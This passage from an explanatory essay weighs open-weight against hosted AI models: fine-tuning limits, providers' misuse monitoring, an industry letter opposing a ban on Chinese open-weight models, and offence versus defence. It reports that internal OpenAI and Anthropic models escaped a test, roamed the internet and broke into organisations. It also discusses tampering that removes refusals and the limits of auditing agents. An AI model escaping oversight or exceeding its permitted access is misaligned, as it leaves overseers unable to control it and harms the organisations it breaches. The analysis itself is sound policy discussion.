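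The argument is weaker for dangerous skills than for refusals. Customers of a hosted model can train it only with the methods and settings the provider offers, which may prevent the kind of long, specialised training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. The rule is good for deciding which models to offer for fine-tuning, but it overstates how much freedom customers have afterwards.

Hosts can reply that they see the training data and later requests, and can stop misuse when they find it. There is some evidence that this works. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case made public in September 2026, in which the host detected and stopped people's use of Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

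One detected case cannot show how many others a host missed, and even the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built missed many attacks. Companies have also been slow to notice what their own models were doing. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April. Those incidents happened in internal testing, so they are weak evidence of how well either company monitors its customers, but they suggest that a company may not notice misuse in time even when it is able to see it.

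Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24, made the opposing case. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. According to Axios, Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Reports give different totals because companies kept adding their names. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50 signatories, CBS News more than 70, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) 235 by August 2. The letter followed reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, many of which American companies use.

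The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still argue against a ban, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many more people find flaws and develop safeguards.

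Refusals that stop attackers can also stop defenders who ask the same questions. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated an attack on its own systems, closed models refused to help, so it used open ones. Still, the government results for Kimi K3 suggest that the best closed models are much stronger at cyber tasks. Defenders might therefore gain more from a host willing to give them special access, though this would help only those the host approves.

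The Center for AI Safety objects that offence generally has the advantage. If someone released a dangerous pathogen, an advanced model might speed up work on a vaccine, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready. The objection is strong in biology but less convincing in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone is harmed. The delay before open models catch up gives defenders some months to do this.

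Research on tampering offers plenty of support for the claim that openness exposes flaws. Outsiders could discover the refusal direction, break TAR and test for planted backdoors because they had the weights. The letter compares this with open-source software, but the comparison is limited because a corrected program protects the users who install it, while an attacker has no reason to install a safer version of a model.
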